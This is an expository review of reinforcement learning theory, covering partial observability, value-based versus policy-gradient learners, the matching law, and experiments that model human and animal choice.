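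*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward on states and actions can express certain simple tasks, and that algorithms can efficiently decide whether a given task is one of them. Suppose an agent passes through two states in turn, has the same two actions available in each, and should take a different action in each state, in either order. Both acceptable policies must earn more than both unacceptable ones. This is impossible because the two acceptable policies together collect the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues reply that this task violates the fifth axiom, and that a richer state, which could include the earlier action, removes the problem.

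*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a different objection, that accepting the hypothesis rules out incomparable or incommensurable goals. Walasek and Brown think people's values are often like that. A richer state would not help, because the disagreement is about whether a single scale exists.

The axioms also concern what counts as a coherent goal. Bowling and colleagues grant that people often choose in ways that violate the theory, but reply that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a guide for designers, but it gives a behavioural modeller no reason to assume that an animal maximises expected discounted reward.

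### Whether value ceases to exist

Value appears in line 1 of the derivation, and the Bellman equation follows from it with further assumptions. Fox and Loewenstein reverse this order when they write that the existence of a value function relies on the Bellman equations. In the game with the prize, tossing the coin adds 2.5 points on average, whatever the player is trying to achieve. So it helps to separate three questions: whether each policy has a score, whether a recursion exists for computing it, and whether choosing the highest-scoring action at each step leads to the best policy.

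| Objective | Score for a fixed policy | Recursion | Choosing greedily finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted return | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility, no discounting | yes | yes | yes |
| Average minus a variance penalty | yes | yes, for the mean and variance together | not in general |
| Chance of reaching 5 points | yes | with the total in the state | with the total in the state |
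| Return with weights $1/(1+t)$ | if the sum is finite | with elapsed time in the state | only by the day-0 weights |
| Entropy of visits | for the policy as a whole | only for temporary rewards | only for temporary rewards |

The variance penalty shows that an objective can have one of these properties without another. Researchers have known since the 1980s how to compute the variance of a fixed policy's return recursively. But suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 from a coin flip, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent should add the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the coin flip can't do this, even if the agent knows the mean and variance of every option.

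Specialists have made the same mistake with CVaR. An agent can correctly evaluate a fixed policy's CVaR by storing a value for each combination of state and risk level. Several published algorithms used such tables to choose actions, assuming that a fine enough grid of risk levels would give the best policy. Hau and colleagues constructed a problem with a single decision in which this assumption fails however fine the grid is. Methods that put the running total in the state don't have this problem.

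An agent that keeps a running total and has correct values can still act badly. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either stop and receive a reward of 1, or wait, receive nothing and face the same choice again. Future rewards are discounted, but the objective depends only on the probability that the return is above zero. Waiting once is as good as stopping, because the agent can still stop later, so both actions have a correct value of 1. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait every time and never receive the reward.

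## Checking the environment: full observability and Markov dynamics

Line 5 of the Bellman derivation holds only if the next state contains all past information relevant to later rewards. Two assumptions about the environment normally guarantee this.

An environment is *Markov* if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. It is *fully observable* if the agent's input is that state. In a maze with two identical-looking corners, the agent's position follows Markov dynamics, but the agent can't see which corner it is in. Now suppose a task's reward depends on the agent's current choice and its previous one. Nothing is hidden, since the agent made both choices, but what it sees on the current trial doesn't determine the reward for each option. Adding the previous choice to the state restores the Markov property, but part of the state is then hidden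 from an agent that doesn't remember that choice. The usual framework for both cases is therefore the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the environment is Markov but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state.

### Two cells that look the same

Suppose a goal lies between two cells that produce the same observation. The agent has to go Right from the left cell and Left from the right cell. A wrong move leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either cell.

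An agent that always goes Right gets 1 if it starts in the left cell and 0 if it starts in the right cell, where it stays forever, so it averages 0.5. An agent that chooses at random reaches the goal with probability 0.5 on each step and otherwise faces the same situation one step later. Its value therefore satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V$, which gives about 0.909.

| Policy | Start in left cell | Start in right cell | Average |
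|---|---|---|---|
| Always Right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Right first, then Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Correct move in each cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third policy needs memory and the fourth needs to see the cell. Among policies that use only the current observation, the random one is best. With full observability, some deterministic policy would always be optimal. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give a similar example with two states, one observation and rewards of $R$ or $-R$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random policy beats every deterministic one by at least $8R$, and $R$ can be arbitrarily large.

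Suppose the agent follows the random policy and stores a value for each action given the observation. Going Right is worth 1 in the left cell and $0.9 \times 0.909 = 0.818$ in the right one, so its average is 0.909. Going Left has the same average. Both averages are accurate, but if the agent acts greedily on them and always breaks the tie the same way, its return falls to 0.5.

So the policy-improvement guarantee described earlier, that switching to an action with an equal or higher value never hurts, fails here. The 0.909 for Right is what the agent gets if it goes Right once and then chooses at random, which soon gets it out of the right cell. If it goes Right every time, it never gets out. With full observability, the agent could switch to Right in the left cell only.

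The two cells also have opposite optimal policies, so no single policy is best in both. Singh and colleagues show that this is a general problem with hidden states, and that "the optimal policy" has no clear meaning until someone chooses how to weight the states. They recommend maximising the average reward per step. If one instead weights each observation's discounted value by how often the observation occurs, this gives the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

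### Values that depend on how the agent explored

With full observability, Q-learning converges to the same values whatever policy the agent follows while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues prove that with hidden states, Q-learning still converges if the agent follows a fixed exploratory policy, but the values it converges to depend on that policy.

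In the two-cell environment, an agent that goes Right 90 percent of the time spends 90 percent of its steps in the right cell. Q-learning's entries then converge to 0.99 for Left and 0.90 for Right. An agent that mostly goes Left ends up with the opposite ranking. Acting greedily on either table earns 0.5. If the agent explores by following its greedy choice most of the time, the experience it gathers under either preference tends to reverse that preference.

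Bootstrapping can also give wrong values for a fixed policy. In an example that Singh and colleagues credit to Sutton, two starting points lead to the same observation without any reward. A reward of 2 then reliably follows if the agent began at the first starting point, but not if it began at the second. A learner that bootstraps after one step gives both starting points the same value, because both lead to the same observation. If the second starting point never led to a reward and the two were equally common, both would get 0.9 instead of 1.8 and 0. Averaging complete returns would give the correct values.

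States still have values here too, contrary to Fox and Loewenstein's claim. As Singh and colleagues point out, a state keeps its value even when the agent can't see it. Under the random policy, each cell still has a value of 0.909. But the agent can no longer compute correct values by recursion on its observations alone.

### Memory and belief states

One remedy is to give the agent memory. In the two cells, remembering whether it has already tried Right is enough to earn 0.95. The whole history of observations and actions is always a sufficient state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

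A more compact remedy is a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. Let $b$ be the probability of being in the left cell. It starts at 0.5, and if the agent goes Right and doesn't arrive, it drops to 0. The Bellman equation holds again with $b$ as the state:

$$Q(b, \text{Right}) = b + (1-b) \times 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1b, \qquad Q(b, \text{Left}) = (1-b) + b \times 0.9 = 1 - 0.1b.$$

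At $b = 0.5$ the two actions are again tied at 0.95. This time any tie-breaking rule works, because a failed move changes the agent's belief and therefore its next action.

Treating beliefs as states makes the state space much larger. Instead of two cells, it now contains every number between 0 and 1, and a belief over $n$ hidden states would require $n-1$ such numbers. In the example the agent holds only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1, because its moves never fail by accident. If the correct move failed one time in five, a first failed Right would lower $b$ to 1/6, a second to 1/26, and so on without end. Updating beliefs also requires a model of the environment, which the agent may have to learn. Singh and colleagues object that such methods usually assume a known number of states, and that whatever the agent learns about control is wasted until its state estimates become accurate.

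Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper also notes that Q-learning often does badly with hidden states, while methods that rely more on total reward than on agreement between successive value estimates often do well.

### Why complete returns do not need the state

REINFORCE is one method that looks at total reward. Suppose its policy gives the probability of each action from the current observation $o$. The probability of a complete run is

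$$\Pr(s_0) \prod_t \Pr(o_t \mid s_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid o_t)\;p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with $\pi$ depend on the agent's parameters. The slopes of all the others are zero, so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,G_0 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\Bigr].$$

The hidden states affect which runs occur and the rewards they produce, but the agent doesn't need to know them to compute the expression in brackets. Baxter and Bartlett note that Williams's REINFORCE therefore gives unbiased gradient estimates in episodic POMDPs, with observations in place of states. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) uses the same form of the path probability to extend its methods to hidden states.

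If an agent goes Right 90 percent of the time in the two cells, the slope for its preference for Right is about −0.12. REINFORCE therefore makes Right less likely on average, and the slope reaches zero only when the agent chooses at random. So the learner finds the best policy available to it, which has a value of 0.909, but it can't reach 0.95 without memory. Subtracting a value baseline from the complete returns doesn't change this.

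### Where a bootstrapped critic goes wrong

Bootstrapping from the critic changes the policy the agent learns. Suppose the agent starts in the left cell 70 percent of the time. The best memoryless policy now goes Right about 63 percent of the time and earns 0.918, and REINFORCE can find it. An actor-critic agent that bootstraps after every step settles on going Right 74 percent of the time, even if it weights later steps by $\gamma^t$ as the theorem requires. It earns 0.909, exactly the same as choosing at random.

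The critic has one value for the observation, so it counts a failed move as equally bad in both cells. A failed move is worse in the right cell, because an agent that mostly goes Right will soon leave the left cell but may stay in the right one for a long time. When the agent goes Right 74 percent of the time, the left cell is worth 0.97 and the right cell 0.77. More training can't fix this, because changing the critic's value affects how fast the policy changes but not where it settles.

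The loss here is small, but it can be much larger. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem in which the agent sees and pushes one moving coordinate while a second, unseen one disturbs it. The agent chooses the gain, which is how hard it pushes back for a given displacement. The best memoryless policy has a control cost only 10.4 percent above that of an ideal controller. But the average update of a one-step actor-critic doesn't reach zero until the gain is 15 times too high, where the cost is 35 percent above that of the best memoryless policy.

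The critic in this problem could represent the true value function exactly, but it goes wrong because the unseen coordinate keeps displacing the one the agent is trying to bring back. This makes the displacement look unusually persistent, so the critic overestimates by a factor of 15 how fast costs rise with it, and the actor pushes too hard. In all six simulations that started at the best memoryless policy, the agent moved away from it, though after 1.2 million steps it had gone only part of the way to the predicted resting point. Using a longer stretch of observed costs before relying on the critic removed the problem. Giving the network memory did not help in these experiments, but Gözel does not claim that memory is useless in general.

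### Accurate values and poor policies

Baxter and Bartlett developed their policy-gradient algorithm, GPOMDP, partly because it needs no knowledge of the hidden state. It uses the fading trace described earlier and works without episodes, which helps because an agent that can't see the state may be unable to tell when it has returned to a starting point. The bias from the fading is small if the trace lasts much longer than the starting state's influence on later states.

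They also had an objection to value-based methods that applies even when the agent can see everything. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a text that dates from about 2000, point out that learning algorithms try to make value estimates accurate, whereas a greedy policy depends only on how the estimates rank the options. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, acting greedily can still lose as much as

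$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

or $18\epsilon$ when the discount factor is 0.9.

Their simplest example has two states, with a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. One action leads to the second state with probability 2/3, the other with probability 1/3, so the agent should always take the first action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values under this policy are 6 and 7. If the agent can only store values of the form $2w$ and $w$, the best fit, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is $w = 4.33$, which gives 8.67 and 4.33. This ranks the first state above the second, so a greedy agent always takes the worse action and halves its average reward. Setting $w = -1$ would give values of −2 and −1, which are far from the true values, but the agent would act optimally.

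The argument shows that a researcher can't infer good choices from accurate values, or bad choices from inaccurate ones. It doesn't show that value-based agents usually act badly, because the restriction to $2w$ and $w$ is artificial and the bound describes a worst case. Following the policy gradient avoids the mismatch between value accuracy and choice quality because the agent optimizes the objective directly, though it may still get stuck at a policy that small changes can't improve but larger ones might.

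### Matching

So far the policy-gradient learners have used complete returns or long traces. An agent that uses only the immediate reward behaves differently, in a way that resembles the *matching law*, a pattern psychologists have observed for decades. When animals and people choose repeatedly between options, each option's share of the choices is often close to the share of total reward, or income, that it has provided. The law implies that every option the subject chooses gives the same average reward per choice.

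To see why immediate reward leads there, let $p$ be the probability of choosing option 1, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ be the average rewards on trials with each choice. The average update to the preference for option 1 is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_2).$$

If the agent continues to choose both options, learning can settle only where $\bar r_1 = \bar r_2$, which is matching. *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (Loewenstein and Seung, 2006) proves a general version for changes in the strength of connections between neurons. Changes that follow the covariance between reward and current neural activity lead to matching, whereas changes that follow the sum of the covariances with all past activity lead to reward maximisation. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) describes the same contrast in terms of traces, with a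 short trace leading to matching and a long one to maximising. Learning with a short trace is faster and copes better when the environment changes.

A covariance rule does not require an expectation of reward. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, which found that a model of part of the fruit fly's brain needed a covariance rule to produce matching, notes that it is enough to subtract the average from one of the rule's two quantities, activity or reward. Seung's version subtracts average activity from current activity, so the learner never stores an average reward.

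If each option gives reward at a fixed rate, always choosing the better one both satisfies the matching law and maximises reward. Matching and maximising lead to different choices when a choice affects the rewards available later. Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) illustrate this in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game* with a model of addiction in which frequent drug use reduces pleasure both on days with the drug and on days without it.

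| Share of drug days | Pleasure of a drug day | Pleasure of another day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Matching occurs at 0.8, where both kinds of day are equally pleasant, but the best constant share is 0.2.

### The sense in which matching is an equilibrium

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the person as a series of separate players, one for each day. Each player cares only about that day's pleasure and knows nothing about earlier choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Taking the drug with probability 0.8 is an equilibrium, because if everyone else does so, both choices give today's player 0.34. All the players would be better off at 0.2 than at 0.8, but each would then gain by taking the drug, which gives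 0.76 instead of 0.46, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Behavior can satisfy the matching law without being an equilibrium. Never taking the drug satisfies the law, since an unchosen option provides no income, but it isn't an equilibrium because a first drug day would give 0.90 instead of 0.50. Loewenstein and colleagues predict that animals and people show only matching that is an equilibrium. Such an equilibrium also requires successive choices to be independent.

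The result depends on both assumptions about the players. If they cared equally about all future days but still couldn't see the past, 0.2 would be an equilibrium. If they also knew their past choices and discounted the future exponentially, the Bellman equation would give the best policy, which usually depends on those choices. Loewenstein and colleagues don't take the assumptions literally, since people remember the past and care about the future. People may instead fail to work out how past and future are connected. In one experiment, the rewards depended on the last 40 choices between two options, giving $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible states. When experimenters have told people how their choices affect later rewards, they have shifted towards the maximising policy.

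Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, distinguish the reward lost by matching from the reward lost by having no memory. In their task, the reward depends on the current and previous choices. Matching earns 0.25 per trial, the best policy without memory earns 0.45, and alternating between the options earns 0.6. They prove that a learner matches if it tries to maximise reward but ignores how its policy affects the reward from each choice. If its state includes the relevant past choices, its policy has no such effect, and the conditions for matching and maximising are the same.

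They tested this in a harder task in which the reward also depended on the choice before last. An actor-critic agent with the last two choices as its state earned the maximum. An agent with only the last choice earned less, and one with no state earned less still. All three had a critic, so an animal that matches may well store values but lack the right state to attach them to. The actor-critic agent in the two cells had the same problem. At 74 percent, with later steps counting for less, a move to the Right was exactly as likely to succeed as a move to the Left.

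## Comparing value learners and policy learners on behaviour

An experimenter can tell a value learner from a policy learner by its choices only in a task where the two would choose differently. Such tasks are harder to find than one might expect. In the toy problem, with the action values of the half-and-half policy, suppose the agent goes Right, then Down, and gets nothing. As before, Q-learning raises its entry for Right from 1.8 to 1.98. REINFORCE with a baseline of 1.4 makes Right less likely, because the return of 0 is below the baseline. The next choice in S should therefore differ. But an actor-critic agent, which stores a policy, would also make Right more likely if it bootstraps from $V(B) = 2$. So this run can show whether an agent bootstraps or waits for the full return, but not whether it compares values when it acts.

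### From a prediction to a comparison

Once they have a task, careful researchers simulate both models on it before collecting data, to check that the models' predictions differ. They then fit each model to each participant by finding the learning rate and other parameters that make the participant's choices most probable. The comparison also needs a *recovery* check, in which the researchers generate artificial choices from each model, fit both models to them, and see whether they can identify which model produced the choices. If they often get this wrong, a better fit to real data is weak evidence for either model. Finally, they run the fitted models through the task, since a model can predict each choice well from the previous ones and still fail to reproduce the overall pattern.

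Recovery can fail even in a well-designed experiment. In *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, Li and Daw (2011) had people repeatedly choose between two options that paid with different probabilities, and showed them the outcomes of both after each choice. According to Hayden and Niv, the choices and the brain signals both suggested that people updated the two options in opposite directions, learning a relative preference rather than two separate values.

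The choices alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose a value learner moves each option's value towards that option's latest outcome, and let $D$ be the difference between the two values. Then

$$D \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,D + \alpha\,(r_1 - r_2).$$

With a softmax rule, the probability of each choice depends only on $D$. The value learner therefore behaves exactly like an agent that stores one relative preference, moves it by the difference between the two outcomes and lets it fade. If $D$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and both options pay 1, the value learner's $D$ drops to 0.36, while a plain policy learner's preference does not change. Apart from step size, the two learners differ only in this fading, and a policy learner's preference can fade too. To distinguish them further, an experimenter has to present the options outside their original pair.

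### Choosing between options from different pairs

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, did this with 28 people. In each of four sessions, the participants learned four fixed pairs of symbols, and each pair came up 24 times. The symbols in two pairs won either €0.50 or nothing, and those in the other two lost either €0.50 or nothing. The good symbol in a pair gave the better outcome 75 percent of the time and the bad one 25 percent. For one winning pair and one losing pair, participants saw only the outcome of the symbol they had chosen; for the other two, they saw the outcomes of both symbols.

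After the last session, the participants took a surprise test. They saw each of the 28 possible pairs of that session's eight symbols four times and chose one symbol each time, without feedback. They had no money at stake, but the researchers asked them to choose as if they did.

A symbol that wins 25 percent of the time is worth 12.5 cents on average, and one that loses 25 percent of the time is worth −12.5 cents. Yet among symbols for which people had seen both outcomes, they more often chose the one that sometimes loses than the one that sometimes wins. They did not show this reversal with symbols for which they had seen only one outcome.

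A learner of relative preferences would make this mistake. During training, getting nothing from a losing pair is better than that pair's average, so it strengthens the choice that led to it. Getting nothing from a winning pair is worse than average, so it weakens the choice. By the end, the learner has a strong preference for the symbol that loses 25 percent of the time and a weak one for the symbol that wins 25 percent of the time. These preferences apply only within a pair, so they mislead the learner when it compares symbols across pairs. Hayden and Niv therefore cite the experiment as evidence for policy learning, and they argue that value learning can't explain it.

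They leave out a second comparison, which supports the opposite conclusion. During training, people chose the good winning symbol and the good losing symbol about equally often. A learner that remembered only its tendencies to choose should therefore choose them equally often in the test. But people chose the good winning symbol significantly more often, whichever kind of feedback they had received. Palminteri and colleagues conclude that people stored something between absolute values and a record of their choice tendencies.

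In their model, the learner keeps a running estimate of what each pair pays on average and subtracts it from every outcome before updating the symbol's value. The true averages are 25 cents for the winning pairs and −25 for the losing pairs, a gap of 50. In the fitted model, the gap reached only 33.6 cents with both outcomes shown and 22.4 with one. If the estimates were symmetrical around zero, the symbols would have roughly these values, in cents:

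| Symbol | Expected value | Pair average fully subtracted | Both outcomes shown | One outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 26.3 |
| Wins 25% | 12.5 | −12.5 | −4.3 | 1.3 |
| Loses 25% | −12.5 | 12.5 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Loses 75% | −37.5 | −12.5 | −20.7 | −26.3 |

When both outcomes were shown, the fitted values for the two middle symbols were −4.8 and 4.9, close to this rough calculation. Incomplete subtraction accounts for the reversal, its absence when people saw only one outcome, and the lead of the good winning symbol.

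The stored quantity resembles an advantage, since it is the value of an option minus the value of its context. To compute it, the learner must also store the context's value. So an experiment that Hayden and Niv cite as evidence for policy learning seems to need a model with two kinds of learned value. Some policy learners might produce similar results. An actor-critic agent whose critic starts at zero would credit early wins in full to the winning symbols, which could give them a lasting lead. Palminteri and colleagues also tested an actor-critic model and report that these comparisons supported their own model. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, a brain-imaging study of 39 people, likewise favours a mixture of an actor-critic system and a separate learner of action values.

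### Values rescaled to their context

A value learner could also make the mistake if it rescaled its rewards. Under *range normalisation*, the learner records where a reward falls between the worst and best outcomes of its context:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Losing nothing then counts as 1 in a losing pair, and winning nothing counts as 0 in a winning pair. The symbol that loses 25 percent of the time gets a value of 0.75 and the one that wins 25 percent of the time gets 0.25, which reproduces the reversal without policy learning. Hayden and Niv concede that range normalisation can explain some other effects of context on choice. But complete rescaling would also give the two good symbols the same value, so this account too works only if the rescaling is partial.

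Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, set out to separate this rule from *divisive* normalisation, in which the learner divides each reward by the sum of the rewards on offer. Their eight experiments had 500 participants in total. In the main design, people learned to choose within two pairs and two trios of options. The narrow pair paid 14 and 50 points on average, and the narrow trio 14, 32 and 50. The wide pair paid 14 and 86, and the wide trio 14, 50 and 86. People then chose between all possible pairs of the ten options without feedback. The researchers simulated the models beforehand and found that accuracy during learning would hardly distinguish them, whereas this second phase would. Applying the two rules to the average payments gives:

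| Option | Average points | Range-normalised | Divisively normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of narrow pair | 50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Best of narrow trio | 50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Best of wide pair | 86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Best of wide trio | 86 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Middle of wide trio | 50 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

People chose the best options of the trios no less often than the best options of the pairs, which is strong evidence against the divisive rule. They chose the 50-point option of the wide trio less often than the 50-point options of the narrow sets, so context clearly mattered. But two results don't fit plain range normalisation. People still preferred the 86-point options to the best options of the narrow sets, and they chose the middle option of a trio hardly more often than the worst. Bavard and Palminteri suggest adding a nonlinear weighting to the range rule.

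None of the three models simulated in advance learns a policy, but a policy learner would tend to produce both results. With full feedback, the policy gradient changes an option's preference in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the policy's current average reward. In the wide trio, the middle option's reward starts out equal to that average. As the agent comes to favour the best option, the average rises towards 86 and the middle option's preference falls, until it is nearer the worst option's than the best's. Wider gaps between rewards also produce larger preferences for the same amount of practice. Model fitting would be needed to tell whether the sizes of the effects match. The experiment separates different kinds of rescaling well, but it wasn't designed to separate rescaled values from learned preferences.

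### Working memory and habit

Both kinds of model may also fit behaviour that other processes produce. People can remember what worked last time, which looks like a very high learning rate, or repeat their earlier choices, which looks like a reluctance to learn from bad outcomes. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people to see how much behaviour reinforcement learning still explains once a model allows for memory.

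In six of the datasets, people learned which of three responses went with each picture in a set of two to six pictures, and the feedback was always accurate. Working memory holds only a few items, so a slower learning process should matter more in larger sets.

Collins's main test compares the two possible wrong responses to each picture. When someone who learns from errors makes a mistake, it should tend to be the one they have made less often before. People showed this tendency in small sets. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, so that people tended to repeat their old errors. Models that combined working memory with a value learner couldn't reproduce this pattern. This was true even when the value learner ignored errors completely, because working memory still steered choices away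 from some past mistakes.

The best model instead combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens whatever response the person makes to a picture, whether right or wrong. On its own, this process performs at chance. But working memory picks the right response often enough for the habit-like process to strengthen it over the wrong ones, and the combination looks much like reinforcement learning. The same kind of model was also best in the seventh dataset, where 34 people learned from feedback that was usually but not always correct.

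This result is as hard to reconcile with policy gradients as with Q-learning, because a standard policy learner also has to strengthen rewarded responses more than unrewarded ones. However, a policy-gradient rule with a very low baseline comes close to a habit. If a correct response earns 1, an error earns 0 and the baseline is −1, the agent scales its updates by 2 and 1, so it strengthens both responses. With a baseline of −10, it scales them by 11 and 10, so the outcome hardly affects the size of the update. This is an extreme form of the committal behaviour that low baselines cause.

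Whether the model contains value depends on how one classifies its working memory, which stores the recent outcomes of particular responses, which the model uses to choose. This memory doesn't keep a running estimate of expected reward, but when the correct response is always rewarded, a single remembered outcome gives that response's exact value.

### Policy-gradient models of new skills

Low baselines also turned up in mice. Most studies of animal learning use animals that already know the task, but Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, analysed 31 mice learning one from scratch, over a median of 22 days and about 12,700 trials. A striped patch appeared on the left or right, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to centre it for a drink of sugar water. A policy-gradient rule fitted the choices better than a temporal-difference value model with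 the same number of weights.

Geadah and Pillow also show that the two models' choice rules are mathematically equivalent, so the policy model's better fit must come from how the models learn, including how they treat randomness. In the value model, noise comes from the mouse's uncertain perception of the patch. In the policy model, the researchers added noise directly to the weights, which they describe as more flexible. Some of the policy model's advantage may come from that flexibility. The researchers also compared the policy gradient with only one value model.

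The baseline fitted to the data was negative on average. With a negative baseline, an error strengthens the wrong response, and the mice did earn less than expected on the trial after an error. This resembles the habit in Collins's model, although the mice's updates still depended on reward. In another study of mice, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, direct policy learning also explained behaviour better than value learning.

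Policy gradients seem especially well suited to motor skills, because movements can vary continuously and a value learner would have to search the whole range for the best one. The simulations of motor practice mentioned earlier cover a virtual throwing game, a cursor that people control through an unfamiliar two-handed mapping, and tracing a narrow arc. In the throwing game, the policy-gradient learner first shifted its average throw and then gradually reduced its variability, much as people do. But the modellers chose learning rates that roughly matched the human pace, and the cursor simulation resembled people closely only when it started from their own early performance. The simulations are good evidence that policy learning is sufficient to produce humanlike motor learning, but weaker evidence that a value learner couldn't do the same.

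### Models found by search

People designed all the models described so far, usually starting from textbook algorithms. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and repeatedly revise short programs that predict a subject's next choice. The search first kept the programs that fitted best, then looked for simpler ones that fitted nearly as well. The five datasets came from people, monkeys, flies and two groups of rats. On subjects held back for testing, the best programs beat the strongest handcrafted models in every dataset. Their normalised likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts each choice, was higher by 5.8 percentage points for the people and by 0.5 to 1.4 points for the animals.

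In the human task, participants repeatedly chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The programs stored a number for each option. When a person chose an option, its latest reward replaced the old number instead of being averaged with it, and the numbers for the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. If someone gets 80 points from an option and then 40 from the same one, the 80 no longer counts in that option's favour, but it has raised the numbers for the alternatives, so it now encourages a switch. A standard value learner would still give the option some credit for the 80. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found that, as predicted, the latest reward encouraged people to repeat a choice and earlier rewards encouraged them to switch.

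This fits Collins's emphasis on working memory, though here the remembered reward does act as a crude action value. The rat results are harder for advocates of relative preferences to explain, because the programs kept separate statistics for each choice, whereas earlier models had a single preference for one side over the other. The monkey results are evidence against treating the appeal of a new option as part of its expected reward, on one common scale, as earlier models did, because the programs kept the two separate. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, also used an automated search and found that people update reward expectations nonlinearly. If an experiment compares only textbook Q-learning and textbook REINFORCE, the better of the two may therefore still be a poor model.

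### Which model is simpler

When two models fit about equally well, researchers prefer the simpler one, and Bennett and colleagues count simplicity in favour of policy learning. Their argument is reasonable for a bandit task. A Q-learner with a softmax rule has two free parameters, a learning rate and a temperature. A plain policy-gradient learner that starts without preferences has only one, because changing its temperature has the same effect as changing its learning rate.

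The usual penalties for complexity count only these parameters. The Akaike information criterion subtracts one unit from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the logarithm of the number of choices for each parameter, or about 2.3 units for 100 choices. Neither penalty would change if the agent had to remember an episode of a thousand steps, so Fox and Loewenstein want memory and computation counted as well.

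The objection is correct in principle, but it makes little difference in the experiments above. Nearly all of them reward each choice immediately, so there is no long episode to remember and the policy learner keeps its advantage. The objection matters more when rewards are delayed.

Fox and Loewenstein also name a third kind of complexity, the assumptions a method makes about the problem. Value-based methods can use less memory because they assume the conditions that make the Bellman equation hold. Policy gradients assume less, which makes them simpler by this criterion, so the longer list of criteria doesn't clearly favour either approach. Fox and Loewenstein accept that there is no ready-made way to combine the criteria into one score.

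Kasenberg and colleagues used *Halstead effort*, a measure that covers more of the algorithm. It uses the number of variables and operations in a program to estimate how hard the program is for a person to understand. Their simplest programs scored about 59 percent as high as the handcrafted models on average. Of the 58 discovered programs, 54 fitted significantly better than the handcrafted models, so the handcrafted models were often not the best trade-off between fit and simplicity. But a rule that is short and easy to read could still be hard for a brain to carry out.

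Some successful policy-gradient models also have many parameters. Geadah and Pillow's detailed version has 25 per mouse, with a separate learning rate, baseline, forgetting rate and two noise levels for each of five inputs.

### Steering people's choices

A model can also be judged by what people can do with it. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report a competition to influence people's choices. Each participant chose between two sides 100 times and tried to collect as many rewards as possible. The competitors had to place 25 rewards on each side and tried to time them so that participants would favour a target side. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, by the designers of one entry, reports 3,521 participants.

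Steering people's choices is a demanding test of a learning model. A model can do well at forecasting the next choice from a person's real history just by predicting that the person will repeat earlier choices. To steer choices, it has to predict correctly how people will respond to a sequence of rewards that nobody has tried on them before. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which launched the competition, describes a schedule optimised for a simulated Q-learner. The simulated learner chose the target side 64 percent of the time, but such a schedule works on people only to the extent that they learn as Q-learners do.

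Marx reports in *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* that a schedule based on the psychological model CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) did better than schedules based on Q-learning and on psychological intuition. Dan and colleagues conclude that quantitative models are ready to be used to shape behaviour, and they propose steering as an alternative to comparing models by likelihood.

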